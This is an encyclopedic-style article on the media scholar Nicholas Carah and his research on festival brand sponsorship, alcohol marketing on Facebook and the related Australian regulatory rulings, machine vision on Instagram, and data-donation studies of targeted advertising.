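# Nicholas Carah: career and research on branding, digital platforms and automated advertising

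## Education, university posts and early research on brands and popular music

Nicholas Carah is a media and communication scholar at the University of Queensland in Brisbane, Australia. He studies advertising and branding on digital platforms such as Facebook and Instagram, which host users' activity, collect data on it and sell advertising. Much of this work concerns the marketing of alcohol. His research began in the 2000s at concerts and festivals sponsored by drinks and phone companies, where he studied what fans and bands did for the sponsors.

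Carah is a professor in the University of Queensland's School of Communication and Arts and directs its Centre for Digital Cultures & Societies, according to his staff profile, *Professor Nicholas Carah*, which lists 118 works between 2004 and 2026. He also sits on the board of the Foundation for Alcohol Research and Education and is a chief investigator at a multi-university research centre, the Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S).

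Carah's earliest works on the University of Queensland list are two papers for an intellectual property conference that the university hosted in December 2004. He wrote "Youth rights to re-pirating originality" alone and the other paper with N. Arnold. By May 2007 he had turned to brands and music in "Are you all coked out?", a paper for the International Communication Association's conference in San Francisco. The university awarded him a PhD in 2008 for the thesis *Empowerment within the brandscapes of popular music culture*, and he received a start-up grant for new staff in 2009.

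Carah was a lecturer in communication when his first book, *Pop Brands*, came out in 2010, according to its author note. He was a senior lecturer by the time of UpLit's biography *Nicholas Carah*, which lists books up to 2016. He was later an associate professor and deputy head of school, according to *Associate Professor Nicholas Carah*, an undated page from the New Zealand research centre SHORE and Whariki. In 2023 he was deputy associate dean for research in the Faculty of Humanities, Arts and Social Sciences. According to ADM+S's *Nicholas Carah*, his teaching earned him a university fellowship in 2018, a faculty award in 2019 and the university's award for teaching excellence in 2020.

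### *Pop Brands*

The research behind the thesis and the book began in 2003, when Carah followed "street teams" in a local hardcore punk scene, as he recounts in the preface to *Pop Brands* (2010). Companies, working through local marketing agencies, recruited young people from a subculture and gave them stickers, CDs, T-shirts and event tickets to share with their friends. The companies wanted people with the taste and standing to make a product belong in the scene. Many of the recruits did not think of this as unpaid work, since they got merchandise, entry to gigs and some status.

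Carah saw two ways to study street teams. A marketing researcher would ask how much value they created for the company and how to get more, while a critic would ask what happens to social life when companies use friendship and taste to sell. In the book, Carah asks how young people, popular music and corporate brand-building connect, which covers both approaches, and draws on both literatures throughout.

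By then, both literatures had stopped treating a brand as a logo with a fixed message. Carah draws heavily on the marketing scholar Douglas Holt, who argued in 2002 that brands do best when companies offer them as raw material from which people build an identity. The result is a brand culture, in which people's everyday activity and expression help give commercial brands their meaning and value. Carah calls the managed version a "brandscape", a social space that a company sets up, fills with the right people and cultural materials, and keeps adjusting so that activity there builds the brand.

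The fieldwork ran from 2005 to 2009. Carah watched people at live music events, in shops and online, and analysed advertisements, websites and other branded texts. He also interviewed fans, musicians, young media-makers, culture-industry workers and marketers at global corporations. The events and programs were mostly Australian, though several of the companies ran versions of them abroad.

Coca-Cola's Coke Live, which toured Australia between 2004 and 2006, is the clearest example of such a space. Fans could get tickets only with reward points, which they earned on a website by entering barcodes from Coke bottles or giving personal, cultural and demographic details. The more they disclosed, the more points they earned. Coke Live was the largest all-ages music tour in the country and, for many teenagers, the easiest way to see their favourite pop bands. Between performances, the audience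 saw branded material on big screens, celebrity endorsements of Coca-Cola, filmed backstage visits and promotions for partners such as Xbox and Motorola. Before the concerts began, Coca-Cola had already sold drinks and built a database on the young people who drank them. The concerts also gave it a crowd whose excitement about the music took place at a Coca-Cola event.

Virgin's V festival, which came to Australia in 2007, promoted its sponsor less bluntly. Fans paid cash and came for the bands. The site had Virgin logos and what marketers call brand activations, which are installations or events that a sponsor builds for people to take part in and share. Customers of Virgin's phone company had their own bars, toilets and hair and make-up services. The organisers encouraged people to use phones and cameras, and fans sent texts and pictures to giant branded screens and posted them on Myspace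 and Facebook, which spread the sponsor's name well beyond the festival grounds, as Carah explained in the University of Queensland's *SJC research rocks the music festivals* (2016). For the 2009 festival, Virgin also ran an online campaign, Right Music Wrongs, that asked fans to vote the rapper Vanilla Ice guilty or innocent of crimes against music.

The difference in tone mattered to Carah. Coke Live came with solemn statements of support for authentic music, and many fans, musicians and industry people found it too overt. Virgin was openly ironic with its audience. Following Holt, Carah argues in *Pop Brands* that when companies try to look as if they support a music scene without commercial motives, audiences get used to each approach and respond with their own irony, so each campaign has to be more self-aware than the last.

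Other chapters deal with people who had more at stake than a day's enjoyment. Jägermeister's Jager Uprising (2005 and 2006) offered local independent bands a gig in a good venue, guaranteed favourable coverage in the street press and a chance to win studio time. Tooheys, a beer company, ran a national contest called Uncharted in which unsigned bands competed for a record deal, media exposure and a festival slot. The computer company HP sent a young fan backstage at the Big Day Out, Australia's largest summer festival, to interview bands and report on the day. The Big Day Out had sold more than two million tickets since 1992. It also sold access to its audience of young people with influence over their friends, and a marketing firm, Peer Group Media, managed those rights.

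The young people in HP's program regarded what they did as work. They did it in exchange for experience and contacts, which they hoped would lead to a career in the creative industries. Carah returned to this exchange in 2011 in the journal *Continuum*, in an article that the University of Queensland lists as "Breaking into The Bubble: Brand-building labour and 'getting in' to the culture industry".

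The book's main argument is that, in all these cases, fans built the brands by doing things they cared about. They picked favourites, took photographs, argued about who was a real musician and pushed to the front of the crowd, and sponsors did not need anyone to praise the product. The argument rests on observation and interviews, which are well suited to showing how people understood what they were doing but are much weaker evidence of how much value any sponsor gained.

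Booksellers print praise for Carah's *Pop Brands* from two American media scholars. Lynn Schofield Clark predicted that students would love the book, and Matt McAllister admired its mix of methods. Their comments are endorsements that help to sell the book, not independent reviews, so they have limited value as outside assessments.

### Musicians and affective labour

In *Brand value*, Carah (2013) shifted his focus from fans to bands and gave the fullest account of affective labour, a concept that runs through all his early work. Affective labour is activity, paid or unpaid, that produces feeling, attention and social ties from which a brand or platform profits. Carah takes the theory from the sociologist Patricia Clough and her colleagues, who treat affect as a capacity "to affect and to be affected" that exists between people rather than within any one person. A fashion chain gives its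 sales staff a look and a manner to perform, whereas the bands in Carah's study had no script. Their sponsors only needed them to draw a crowd and get people talking and sharing in a setting the sponsor controlled.

The article covers programs that Virgin, Jack Daniel's, Tooheys Extra Dry, Jägermeister, Coca-Cola and Levi's ran in Australia between 2005 and 2010. Carah quotes eleven participants: three people who managed programs for the brands, two band managers, and six musicians or bands. None of the musicians made a steady living from music, and the programs often paid them nothing. Carah does not generalise from these musicians to the whole music industry.

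People on the sponsors' side described a partnership. One, who ran a fashion brand's program, told Carah that record companies could no longer afford to develop careers, that musicians now approached brands themselves, and that the relationship was "symbiotic". Tooheys' brand manager talked about giving something of value to the drinkers the company wanted to reach. Carah reports that Uncharted and related marketing quadrupled the beer's association with music, but does not give the figures behind the claim.

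Many of the musicians talked similarly. They counted friend requests, song plays and website visits to judge whether a program had been worth it. Some paid for their own promotional gigs to win votes in a sponsor's contest, and some of them also bought the fans' drinks. One Uncharted contestant had worried about promoting beer in a country with an alcohol problem, but her doubts faded when nobody from Tooheys told her to hold a bottle or mention the product.

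Musicians also distanced themselves from the sponsors, often in the same conversation. A member of a band on the Coke Live tour insisted they were there to play music, not to endorse Coke, but a bandmate conceded that in a way they were endorsing it. A musician who had entered Virgin's contest for unsigned bands called it "super-contrived" and mocked the old people trying to be cool, but had still said the required line to the camera. The rock singer Tim Rogers thanked Jack Daniel's "for ruining my marriage" from the stage at one of the company's gigs.

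Carah's reading of that joke is the most original part of the article. Jack Daniel's has to tell its customers to drink responsibly, so it could never link its whiskey with excess and heartbreak itself. Rogers could, and the link suits the whiskey's place in rock mythology. More generally, a band that sneers at its sponsor keeps the independence that made its audience worth reaching. On this view, the brand gains value whatever the musicians believe or say, as long as they turn up and people pay attention.

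This theory explains a good deal, but it is hard to test. If enthusiasm and mockery both build the brand, no interview could count against the theory. Testing it would require other evidence, for example from sales, surveys of people who heard the jokes, or bands that turned the sponsors down, and Carah's study has no such comparison. Carah also acknowledges that the musicians sometimes distanced themselves from the brand in answer to questions that had drawn their attention to it.

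### Empowerment or exploitation

In *Pop Brands*, Carah describes marketers' optimistic view that interactive branding gives power to consumers, who now shape what a brand means and can make demands on the company that owns it. Critics replied that the consumers were working for nothing. The dispute extended beyond music to digital media. An article on it, *User-generated content, free labour and the cultural industries*, refers back to the theorist Tiziana Terranova, who in 2004 described the free labour of internet users as "simultaneously voluntarily given and unwanted, enjoyed and exploited".

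Carah sides with the critics, though he does not regard fans as dupes, as critics sometimes do. He told the University of Queensland that young people "aren't fooled by these tactics" and did not mind them, provided they got something in return. That sounds close to the marketers' position, but in the book he concludes that companies exploited people's labour and social lives more efficiently than ever while promising to empower them. He can hold both views because he thinks that seeing through a campaign does not stop it from working.

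Carah's argument focuses on who controls the setting. A band at a sponsored gig could choose its songs and insults, but it had no say over the venue deal, the website, the data or how the company used the crowd, and it had little claim on any resulting value. He concludes that anyone who wants to challenge this kind of branding should look at the structures underneath the communication, since changing what participants think will not change those structures.

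The case for these programs is stronger than this conclusion allows. Bands appeared on television and at festivals, and one on the Coke Live tour told Carah that Coca-Cola was doing more to promote it than its last record label had. Carah maintains that such programs bring no lasting opportunities, yet the band that had derided Virgin's contest later became better known, played for other brands and licensed its music to advertisers, reportedly with creative control. It is impossible to tell from one case whether the contest helped. One of the Jägermeister musicians quit his band because it was turning into a business and he had wanted to play great music for friends.

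## Alcohol brands on Facebook and the work with Sven Brodmerkel, 2011 to 2017

Around 2011, as the drinks companies from the festival research were moving their promotions to Facebook, Carah began working with Sven Brodmerkel, a media scholar at Bond University on Queensland's Gold Coast. Their joint work started with studies of *The Gruen Transfer*, an ABC television program in which advertising professionals analysed commercials for a general audience. They had also been monitoring the Facebook pages of Australian alcohol brands since late 2010. In 2012 they complained about two of those pages, and Australia's advertising regulators had to decide for the first time whether a brand's Facebook page was an advertisement.

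### The complaint about Victoria Bitter and Smirnoff

Apart from government limits on when alcohol advertisements could run on television, the industry regulated itself through two codes. The Australian Association of National Advertisers' Code of Ethics covered taste and decency in advertising for any product, and the Advertising Standards Board ruled on complaints under it. The Alcohol Beverages Advertising Code (ABAC) applied only to alcoholic drinks. It banned advertisements that encouraged excessive drinking or presented alcohol as a cause of social or sexual success, and it required adults shown in advertisements to be over 25 unless they were in a crowd or the background.

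A separate panel ruled on complaints under the alcohol code. The industry paid for the scheme, and three drinks associations sat on the five-member committee that appointed the panel, according to ABAC's *Information paper to support the Inquiry into strategies to reduce alcohol abuse* (2013). The panel had some independence, since one of its three members came from the health sector and nobody who had worked for the drinks industry in the previous five years could join.

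Brodmerkel and Carah (2013) explain in *Alcohol Brands on Facebook* that the complaint grew out of a study of 14 brands' pages. Victoria Bitter (VB), a beer then owned by Foster's, often posted questions and prompts for its fans. One Friday afternoon it posted "it's nearly 5pm – time to crack the weekend's first VB", and fans replied that they had started hours ago or were "on the 8th already". When VB asked what an Australia Day barbecue needed, some fans answered with crude remarks about women. Smirnoff, Diageo's vodka, relied on pictures, and in 2011 it posted more than 8,000 photographs of people at its events and bars, many of whom looked younger than 25.

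Brodmerkel and Carah asked the regulators to consider encouragement of heavy drinking, the apparent age of the people in the photographs, discriminatory comments, and the suggestion that alcohol brings social success. They also cited a 2011 case in which the Federal Court held a health company, Allergy Pathway, responsible for misleading comments by its Facebook fans because the company knew about the comments and left them up. They sent the same complaint to the Alcohol Advertising Review Board, which public health campaigners had set up that year and which had no power to enforce its decisions.

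Both companies denied that the material was advertising. Foster's compared the comments on the VB page to conversation in a pub, called them statements of personal preference and argued that it did not have reasonable control over them. It also told the Board that checking comments before they appeared was not commercially feasible, according to Mondaq's *Face Off Over Facebook!* (2012), a legal summary of the case. In its reply, included in Ad Standards' *Case Report* (2012), Diageo described the Smirnoff page as a way to network with adults who mostly bought the vodka already. It argued that the photographs were there for the benefit of the people in them.

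Diageo had less basis than Foster's for claiming that it lacked control. It told the Board that its agency reviewed every photograph before posting it and that it moderated comments for offensive language. The agency checked that the people pictured were at least 18, the legal drinking age, but the alcohol code set the minimum at 25. Brodmerkel and Carah say that both brands used the lack-of-control defence, but they take the phrase from the VB case, and it does not describe Diageo's position well.

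### What the regulators decided

On 11 July 2012 the Board ruled that the Code of Ethics applied to both pages, and to comments by users as well as posts by the companies. It reasoned that a Facebook page promotes a product and that the advertiser has "a reasonable degree of control" over it. The Board then found VB in breach. Roach (2012) reported in *CUB responsible for users' 'obscene' Facebook comments* that the comments on VB's page were sexist, homophobic and obscene.

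The Board dismissed the complaint against Smirnoff. Its members thought the people in the photographs looked confident and in control, and that a picture of many empty vodka bottles did not show how many people had emptied them. The Board left the question of age to the alcohol panel.

The panel's decisions are dated 16 August. *Ruling on alcohol brands Facebook sites will shake up social media marketing*, Brodmerkel and Carah's article in The Conversation, recounts the panel's finding that VB's own posts did not break the alcohol code by themselves but encouraged excessive drinking when read with the replies. In the Smirnoff case, the panel rejected the claim that pictures of young men with their arms around the brand's female promoters linked vodka with sexual success. The Alcohol Advertising Review Board looked at the same pictures beside fans' comments, including "Like a pimp", and upheld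 that part of the complaint. Smirnoff took down all the photographs after the panel's decision. Brodmerkel and Carah imply that some had broken the code, most likely the rule on age.

The researchers' later accounts are less exact than these records. The abstract of their 2013 article dates the Board's decisions to September, two months too late. In their 2015 report *Breaching the code*, Carah, Brodmerkel and Shaul write that the Board and the panel "both upheld the complaint", although the Board dismissed the Smirnoff case. Both regulators did accept the researchers' argument that the codes covered brand pages and the comments on them.

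That principle mattered because VB had found a way around the alcohol code, whether or not it meant to. A brewer could not advertise the idea of having drunk eight beers by five o'clock on a Friday, but it could ask an innocent question and let its customers supply the idea. Jack Daniel's had gained in much the same way from a singer's joke about his ruined marriage. If regulators had judged only the company's words, VB would not have breached the code. Brodmerkel and Carah denied that the rulings censored drinkers, who could still say what they liked on their own pages or in the pub.

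The industry disliked the decision. Diageo's chief executive said it was "strange" to hold brand owners responsible for what people say about brands, and its chief marketing officer, Andy Fennell, called any such ruling "an alarm bell", according to Drinks International's *Facebook ruling "strange" says Diageo* (2012). The Australian branch of the Interactive Advertising Bureau, the online advertising trade body, warned that the ruling would be a burden and hurt the development of social media, according to Netimperative's *IAB clashes with regulator over Facebook fan comments ruling* (2012). The Board's rulings were not legally binding, but a commissioner of the national consumer regulator also said that large companies should remove unlawful comments within a day.

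ABAC, which managed the alcohol code, was less concerned. In a paper for a New South Wales parliamentary inquiry in early 2013, it said the code covered users' content on pages that alcohol companies controlled. It reported that its panel had made 36 determinations on complaints from 2012 and upheld seven, and that the advertiser agreed to withdraw or change the material in all seven cases. Independent reviewers had also checked 1,229 advertisements and packages that year before they appeared. But under the scheme's rules, beer and spirits companies were not expected to submit internet advertising for that check, so the scheme relied on complaints to identify problems on Facebook.

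### Counting posts, likes and breaches

Because two pages were too few to show how common such posts were, Carah (2014) collected the 2012 posts of the 20 most popular alcohol brands on Facebook in Australia for *Like, Comment, Share*. By the end of that year, the brands had more than 2.5 million followers between them. They had posted over 4,500 items, which followers had liked, shared or commented on more than 2.3 million times. The average brand posted four times a week, and the busiest almost twice a day.

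Timing was one of the clearest patterns. Brands posted most often on Fridays and between 3pm and 5pm, when many people were about to finish work and the posts could refer to an end-of-week drink. Other posts were timed around sport, music festivals and public holidays. Brands also created places and events to generate content for their pages, such as Jägermeister's Hunting Lodge at music festivals and an island that the beer brand XXXX Gold used for promotions. Carah had studied this kind of brand activation in his earlier research, but the photographs taken there could now be posted on Facebook.

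Carah's counts measure how active brands were and how people responded, but not whether anyone drank more. The closest the report's introduction comes to evidence on sales is a claim by Diageo, which announced a partnership with Facebook in 2011 and credited its activity there with a 20% increase in sales. The figure was Diageo's own, and the company had reason to praise the deal.

Carah, Brodmerkel and their research assistant Michelle Shaul re-examined the 2012 posts to see whether VB's behaviour was unusual. The Foundation for Alcohol Research and Education, which also campaigns for tighter rules, funded the work. Four people judged 40 posts and their comments against the two codes and found 76 breaches, counting only those that at least two of them identified. The team also reviewed all the brands' Friday posts and judged that 17.8% appeared to break a code, 83% of them because they referred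 to excessive drinking.

The figure of 76 comes from 40 posts that the researchers selected, so it is weak evidence about the thousands they left out. They could also count a breach even if half the judges saw nothing wrong. The Friday figure is more useful because it covers every post on that day, though drinking was most likely to come up on a Friday. Neither figure is a good test of whether brands obeyed the rulings, since more than half of 2012 had passed before the Board made its decision.

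Carah and colleagues also criticised a revised alcohol code released in 2014. They thought it suited Facebook even less than the old one in some respects and gave brands more freedom to engage with consumers online. As well as stricter policing of comments, they wanted regulators to monitor pages without waiting for complaints, to treat sponsorship and events as part of advertising, and to consider the volume, timing and targeting of posts.

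By then Facebook had changed how brands reached people. In the early years of brand pages, a company could reach its followers for free, and when a follower liked or commented on a post, friends might see it too. From 2012 Facebook cut back this free reach and sold companies promotion for their posts instead. Brands bid in automated auctions for places in the feeds of the people they wanted to reach, at the times and locations they chose. A beer company could, for example, show a football post to young male fans on the evening of a match. These promoted posts looked like any other item in the feed.

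To see how this affected alcohol marketing, Carah, Meurk and colleagues studied the top 20 brands' pages in 2012 and 2014 for *Emerging social media "platform" approaches to alcohol marketing* (2017). Carla Meurk was a public health researcher at the University of Queensland, and the other two authors were statisticians in New Zealand. They could compare only 13 brands across the two years, because one had dropped out of the top 20 and six, including Smirnoff and Jägermeister, had merged their Australian pages into global ones.

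| Measure, 13 brands | 2012 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Fans | 1,752,978 | 2,658,449 |
| Posts per week, all brands together | 46.4 | 41.1 |
| Median likes per post | 196 | 392.5 |
| Median comments per post | 25 | 18 |
| Median shares per post | 3 | 24 |

Total interactions rose by 9% while the number of fans grew by 52%, so each fan interacted less on average, but the typical post drew more interactions. Brands posted slightly less often, and interactions were spread more evenly across posts, with fewer very popular ones. The most popular post of 2012 had 22,277 likes, against 14,346 for the most popular of 2014. People also shared posts more and commented less, so the kind of conversation that had got VB into trouble was becoming less common on these pages. Comments fell most sharply for brands whose fans were mainly aged 18 to 24.

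The researchers connected these changes to Facebook's new advertising model, which is plausible, but their data could not establish the link. They could not tell from public counts of likes and shares which posts a company had paid to promote, and Facebook did not publish how its algorithm chose what people saw. The six brands that went global also leave a serious gap in the data, because they included some of the biggest names in spirits.

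### From content rules to algorithmic brands

Brodmerkel and Carah had already decided by 2013 that winning the complaint would achieve little. Advertising codes treat an advertisement as a fixed message whose meaning a panel can judge. On Facebook, a photograph could appear in hundreds of feeds with different comments, and the brand might care little about what any one comment meant. They thought the value came from the ties among people, their friends and the brand, and from the data those ties produced. They wanted regulators to look at the participation companies invited and the information they collected.

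In 2016 Carah and Meurk made a similar case to public health researchers, in a reply to a review of digital alcohol marketing by Tim Lobstein and colleagues. They argued that focusing on the content of advertisements overlooks the role of platforms. The 2017 article explains that studies of alcohol marketing usually assume that a company sends a defined message through a neutral medium to an audience that only receives it. On Facebook, users helped to make and spread the message, and Facebook itself decided who saw it and learned from their reactions. Someone who posted a picture of a night out, with no brand in it, could still be supplying data that would help a brewer to find them later.

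This is a strong argument against relying on content rules alone, but a less convincing reason to think that content hardly matters. Diageo employed people to remove offensive remarks from its page, so it evidently cared what appeared next to its logo, and the VB ruling shows that a panel could consider context when it wanted to. Limits on targeting or data collection would also be harder to put into practice. A regulator would need to see both, and Brodmerkel and Carah noted that outsiders already could not see much of this activity.

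Carah developed the theory behind these proposals in "Algorithmic brands", published online in *New Media & Society* in 2015. The article revisits Coca-Cola, Virgin and Smirnoff at Australian music festivals and treats the ten years from 2005 as a series of experiments. Brands tried ways to get crowds to use their phones, first with texts to big screens and later with photographs for Facebook, and kept what worked. Carah's main claim is that brands helped shape social media as advertising systems. An algorithm that ranks posts by people's responses depends on a constant supply of posts, and sponsors became skilled at getting people to produce them.

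Smirnoff, for example, paid festivals for access and sent photographers into the crowd. Its agency put the pictures on Facebook, where people looked for themselves and tagged their friends. Each tag, like or comment could carry the picture into more feeds, under the name of someone the viewer knew. It also recorded a connection between the person who responded, their friends, a kind of music and a brand of vodka. On this account, the picture was both an advertisement and a way to collect data, and its content could be quite dull. Smirnoff deleted the photographs in 2012, and Brodmerkel and Carah considered losing those connections more important than losing the images.

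The affective labour of Carah's early work is still present here, since fans supplied the attention and friendship that spread the pictures. The new element is calculation, because Facebook could count the responses and use them to decide what to show next, whereas a sponsor in *Pop Brands* could only hope to benefit from an excited crowd.

Brodmerkel and Carah extended the argument to advertising in general in their book *Brand Machines, Sensory Media and Calculative Culture* (2016). Phones and other devices register where people are and what they do, and marketers can use that information to adjust what happens to them next. They see a brand as part of this machinery as well as a set of meanings. In 2013 they had noticed a related change in advertising, as some practitioners were arguing that getting people to act worked better than changing their minds first. Someone who posts a photo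 they took of a vodka bar has acted for the brand, whatever they think of it.

Carah also studied Hello Sunday Morning, an Australian organisation that began in 2009 and asked people to give up drinking for a time, set themselves a goal and blog about their progress. With Meurk and the addiction researcher Wayne Hall, he examined who took part, and with Meurk and Daniel Angus, he used text-analysis software to study what they wrote. The team called the mixture of self-expression and experiment they found "reflectivism". Like the alcohol brands, Hello Sunday Morning got people to tell stories about drinking to an online audience and ended up with a detailed record of their lives. The participants had chosen to change their habits, so the studies are better evidence of how they used the site than of whether it made them drink less.

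## Machine vision and the observation of targeted advertising, 2018 to 2026

Daniel Angus, a digital media researcher and professor at the Queensland University of Technology (QUT), had worked with Carah on the Hello Sunday Morning blogs. The two next studied how Instagram could use pictures of a music festival. Both later joined a larger group that collects the ads that platforms show to particular people.

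In "Algorithmic brands", Carah had described how photographs became useful to Facebook once people tagged and liked them. Carah and Angus (2018), in *Algorithmic brand culture*, extended the argument to what the pictures showed. They studied Splendour in the Grass, a multi-day Australian festival that draws more than 40,000 people. Sponsors build installations there that they hope will be what marketers call "Instagrammable". Visitors pose in front of them and post the pictures as part of a story about their weekend.

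Those pictures can also train machine vision, software that classifies what is in an image, such as faces, objects and logos. If the software associates the graphic on a T-shirt with a brand, Instagram can use that association to choose an ad for the person who posted the picture. Better targeting gives sponsors a reason to keep buying ads and building installations. Carah and Angus call this algorithmic brand culture, meaning branding in which users' stories and images also train platform algorithms.

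Anyone can watch the first half of this process at the festival or on Instagram. The training and targeting happen inside the company, so Carah and Angus had to infer them from how such systems generally work. They urged media researchers to build similar software and test what it could do with the same pictures.

### The Image Machine

Carah and Angus built a set of programs called the Image Machine with Adam Smith, a colleague at the University of Queensland. Instagram had retired the official channel through which outside software could request its data, so the Image Machine controlled a web browser, opened Instagram's public pages for a hashtag or a place, and saved what Instagram sent back. It could also remove user names and blur faces. Carah, Angus and Smith (2019), in *Critical Simulation*, report gathering 265,000 images with hashtags associated with Splendour in the Grass.

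They sorted the images in two ways. In supervised classification, people choose the categories beforehand and train the software on examples of each. For this the team used Detectron, a program that Facebook had developed and used itself. In one test picture, it outlined each beer bottle in a different colour. In unsupervised classification, the software groups images by similarities in features such as colour and composition, without preset categories. People then have to work out what, if anything, the images in each group have in common.

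Carah, Angus and Burgess applied the unsupervised method to 13,000 of the festival's images in *Tuning machines* (2022). Their software described each image as a list of numbers, so that similar images had similar numbers. They found that the groups were most useful for searching. Given the numbers for an artwork, a sponsor's installation or a typically feminine pose, the software could find similar pictures, and through them other people and moments. An advertiser using such a system would not need to know or name what those people had in common. This would be harder to regulate than targeting people by a label such as "beer", since there might be no label to ban.

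The experiment shows that such software can find commercially useful patterns in ordinary festival photographs. Instagram has far more images and computing power, so it could presumably do at least as well. But the Image Machine cannot show which software Instagram ran on these pictures, what it did with the results or whether any sponsor benefited. Carah and his co-authors claimed only to mimic the fundamentals of a platform's approach on a smaller scale.

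From 2020 to 2024 the Australian Research Council funded a wider project on Instagram, which QUT administered. According to the University of Queensland's *Using machine vision to explore Instagram's everyday promotional cultures*, the project added food and lifestyle sports to the festival research. QUT lists among the project's publications a 2021 article by Carah, Angus and others that used machine vision to measure how often alcoholic drinks appear in people's Instagram pictures. For the final part of the project, Carah, Brown and colleagues, in *Scroll, Print, Algorithmically Cluster*, brought Instagram users into the image analysis.

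### Young people's screenshots

A simulation cannot show which ads people receive. Many are dark ads, which only their recipients see and which leave little or no public record. Carah's later work tries to make advertising more observable, so that people outside a platform can see more of what ads it shows, to whom and how often. Its main method is data donation, in which volunteers share data from their own accounts or devices.

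*The Social Media & Unhealthy Marketing Project* (Robards, Carah and colleagues, 2023) used the simplest version of the method, which needed only a phone. Between February and May 2021, the researchers asked 204 people aged 16 to 25 in the state of Victoria to spend a week taking screenshots of ads for alcohol, gambling and unhealthy food. Participants texted the screenshots to the researchers, who texted back questions about what they were seeing. Those who finished received a $100 gift card. Carah directed the study with Brady Robards of Monash University, and the health promotion agency VicHealth set the research questions.

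The volunteers sent in 4,601 usable ads, of which 63% were for food, 30% for alcohol and 7% for gambling. The researchers had asked for only these kinds of ads, so the figures do not measure how much of anyone's feed such ads took up. Taking screenshots may have changed the feeds. One woman noticed more ads for the lottery game Keno, which she had never played, and wondered whether she had accidentally tapped on one. The researchers thought this was a reasonable explanation.

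Robards and colleagues counted 97% of the ads as dark to some degree. Most of these could appear in the Ad Library, a public archive run by Facebook's parent company, Meta, but only while the campaign was running and with very little information on whom it targeted or reached. Another 12% were in formats, mostly on Snapchat, YouTube and TikTok, that no public library covered. Only 3% were on an advertiser's public page, where an outsider could reliably find them. In 2012, Carah studied alcohol marketing by reading brands' pages, but by 2021 that method would have missed nearly all the ads these volunteers saw.

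Eighty-three of the participants also downloaded and shared two lists from Facebook. One named the advertisers that had uploaded data about them. A shop, for example, can upload its customers' email addresses or phone numbers, and Facebook will match them to accounts and look for similar people. The other list showed their advertising interests, which are labels such as "beer" that Facebook attaches to users and advertisers can use to target them. On average, 194 advertisers had uploaded data about each person, and Facebook had assigned them 787 interests, including 6.3 related to alcohol. Five 17-year-olds had 41 alcohol-related interests between them.

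Carah said that Facebook assigned more alcohol-related interests to participants who drank more, and took this as a sign that it was learning who drank most from their online activity. The study found a similar pattern for food. People who ate unhealthy food every day had an average of 43 related interests, compared with 37 for those who ate it monthly and three for those who ate it less often. The last average is based on very few people, because only nine of the 204 participants gave that answer and fewer than half of all participants shared their Facebook data. The pattern fits Carah's explanation but does not show that the interest labels or ads led anyone to drink or eat more.

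The most widely publicised finding concerned children. In a press release about the study, *Facebook and Instagram are bombarding young people*, the Foundation for Alcohol Research and Education (FARE), on whose board Carah now sits, said that alcohol ads appeared in the Facebook feeds of 93% of the 16- and 17-year-olds. Robards and colleagues put the share who saw alcohol ads at 67%.

The two figures measure different things. The 93% comes from a survey question about how often participants saw alcohol ads on social media in general, not just on Facebook. It counts all the minors except the 6.9% who answered "never", so it includes the 34.5% who answered "barely ever". The 67% is the share of minors who sent in at least one alcohol ad during their week. The research report gives this as 34 people, but 34 of the study's 54 minors is 63%, so one of its numbers is slightly wrong.

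The screenshots are better evidence than the survey, since the researchers could look at every ad. The screenshots may still miss some exposure, because people had to notice an ad to capture it. One 17-year-old said he had not noticed alcohol ads until the researchers asked him to look. FARE mistakenly counted all 54 minors among the 83 people who shared their Facebook data, when the 54 were part of the full group of 204.

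Meta's general policy, according to its *Transparency Report* (2024), prohibits showing alcohol ads to anyone under 18. The minors in the study sent in 104 alcohol ads, 49 of them sponsored items on Facebook and Instagram, so the rule evidently did not keep all such ads from them. Some may have signed up with a false date of birth, in which case Facebook would have treated them as adults. Another 26 of the ads were influencers' posts, and companies may not have paid to promote some of these.

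### Counting ads in Meta's library

Despite its gaps, the Ad Library let researchers count alcohol companies' ads. Hayden, Brownbill and colleagues (2023) did this in *Alcohol advertising on social media*, a FARE report. Lauren Hayden was a doctoral student at the University of Queensland, Aimee Brownbill worked for FARE, and Carah and Angus were among the other authors. They counted 39,820 distinct ads that 351 alcohol producers, retailers and venues ran on Facebook and Instagram in the year to November 2022, or about 765 a week. Advertisers published the most new ads in December.

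Two thirds of the retailers' ads had a "Shop Now" button, which can take someone from seeing a drink to ordering it in a few taps. By contrast, a sponsor at the festivals Carah studied in the 2000s hoped that a good time would make people think well of its drinks.

In FARE's *Alcohol companies ply community with 40,000 alcohol advertisements a year*, Carah said the count showed thousands of alcohol ads "being pushed into social media feeds". Except for political ads, Meta did not publish how much advertisers spent, whom they targeted or how many people saw the ads. Hundreds of versions of one ad could reach far fewer people than a single version of another. The count is good evidence of how active the advertisers were, but weak evidence of how much alcohol advertising a typical person saw.

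### The Australian Ad Observatory

Researchers at ADM+S built a tool that collected ads automatically so they could find out which ones people saw. ADM+S's *The Australian Ad Observatory Project* lists Mark Andrejevic of Monash University as lead investigator, and Angus, Jean Burgess and Christine Parker among the chief investigators. Carah was an associate investigator and led the alcohol strand, working with Hayden. He became one of five co-leaders in the project's second phase.

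ADM+S (2025) called him an associate investigator in an article dated 14 July 2025, but his current profile at the centre lists him as a chief investigator, so his position most likely changed after that date. The profile also lists him as deputy director of the Australian Internet Observatory, which provides infrastructure for monitoring online platforms independently.

The Ad Observatory opened to the public in October 2021. *The Australian Ad Observatory Technical and Data Report* (Angus, Obeid and colleagues, 2024) describes how it worked. Volunteers installed a browser plugin and answered questions about themselves, including their age, gender, education and income. When they used Facebook, the plugin copied the text, pictures and video of each ad marked "Sponsored". It also copied Facebook's answer to "Why am I seeing this ad?", which might be the person's age, location or interests.

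The plugin sent all this to a database without the volunteer's name. Other software then read any words in the pictures and looked for logos, so researchers could search for a brand even if the accompanying text did not mention it. Volunteers could also look through the ads the plugin had collected from them.

By December 2023 the project had collected 357,849 unique ads from more than 2,000 participants, according to Nickels (2024), in *ADM+S researchers to reveal findings from the largest collection*. It also recorded repeat appearances, which the Ad Library does not show. In 2022, volunteers saw 279,450 different ads 728,925 times in total.

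The number of participants overstates how many people supplied the ads. About a third of those who signed up never donated any, apparently because Facebook showed them a version of its page where the plugin could not find the ads. Facebook also disguised ads in its page code to defeat ad blockers, and changes to that code interrupted collection for parts of 2022. Donations were also very uneven, with one volunteer supplying 25,788 of the 2022 sightings.

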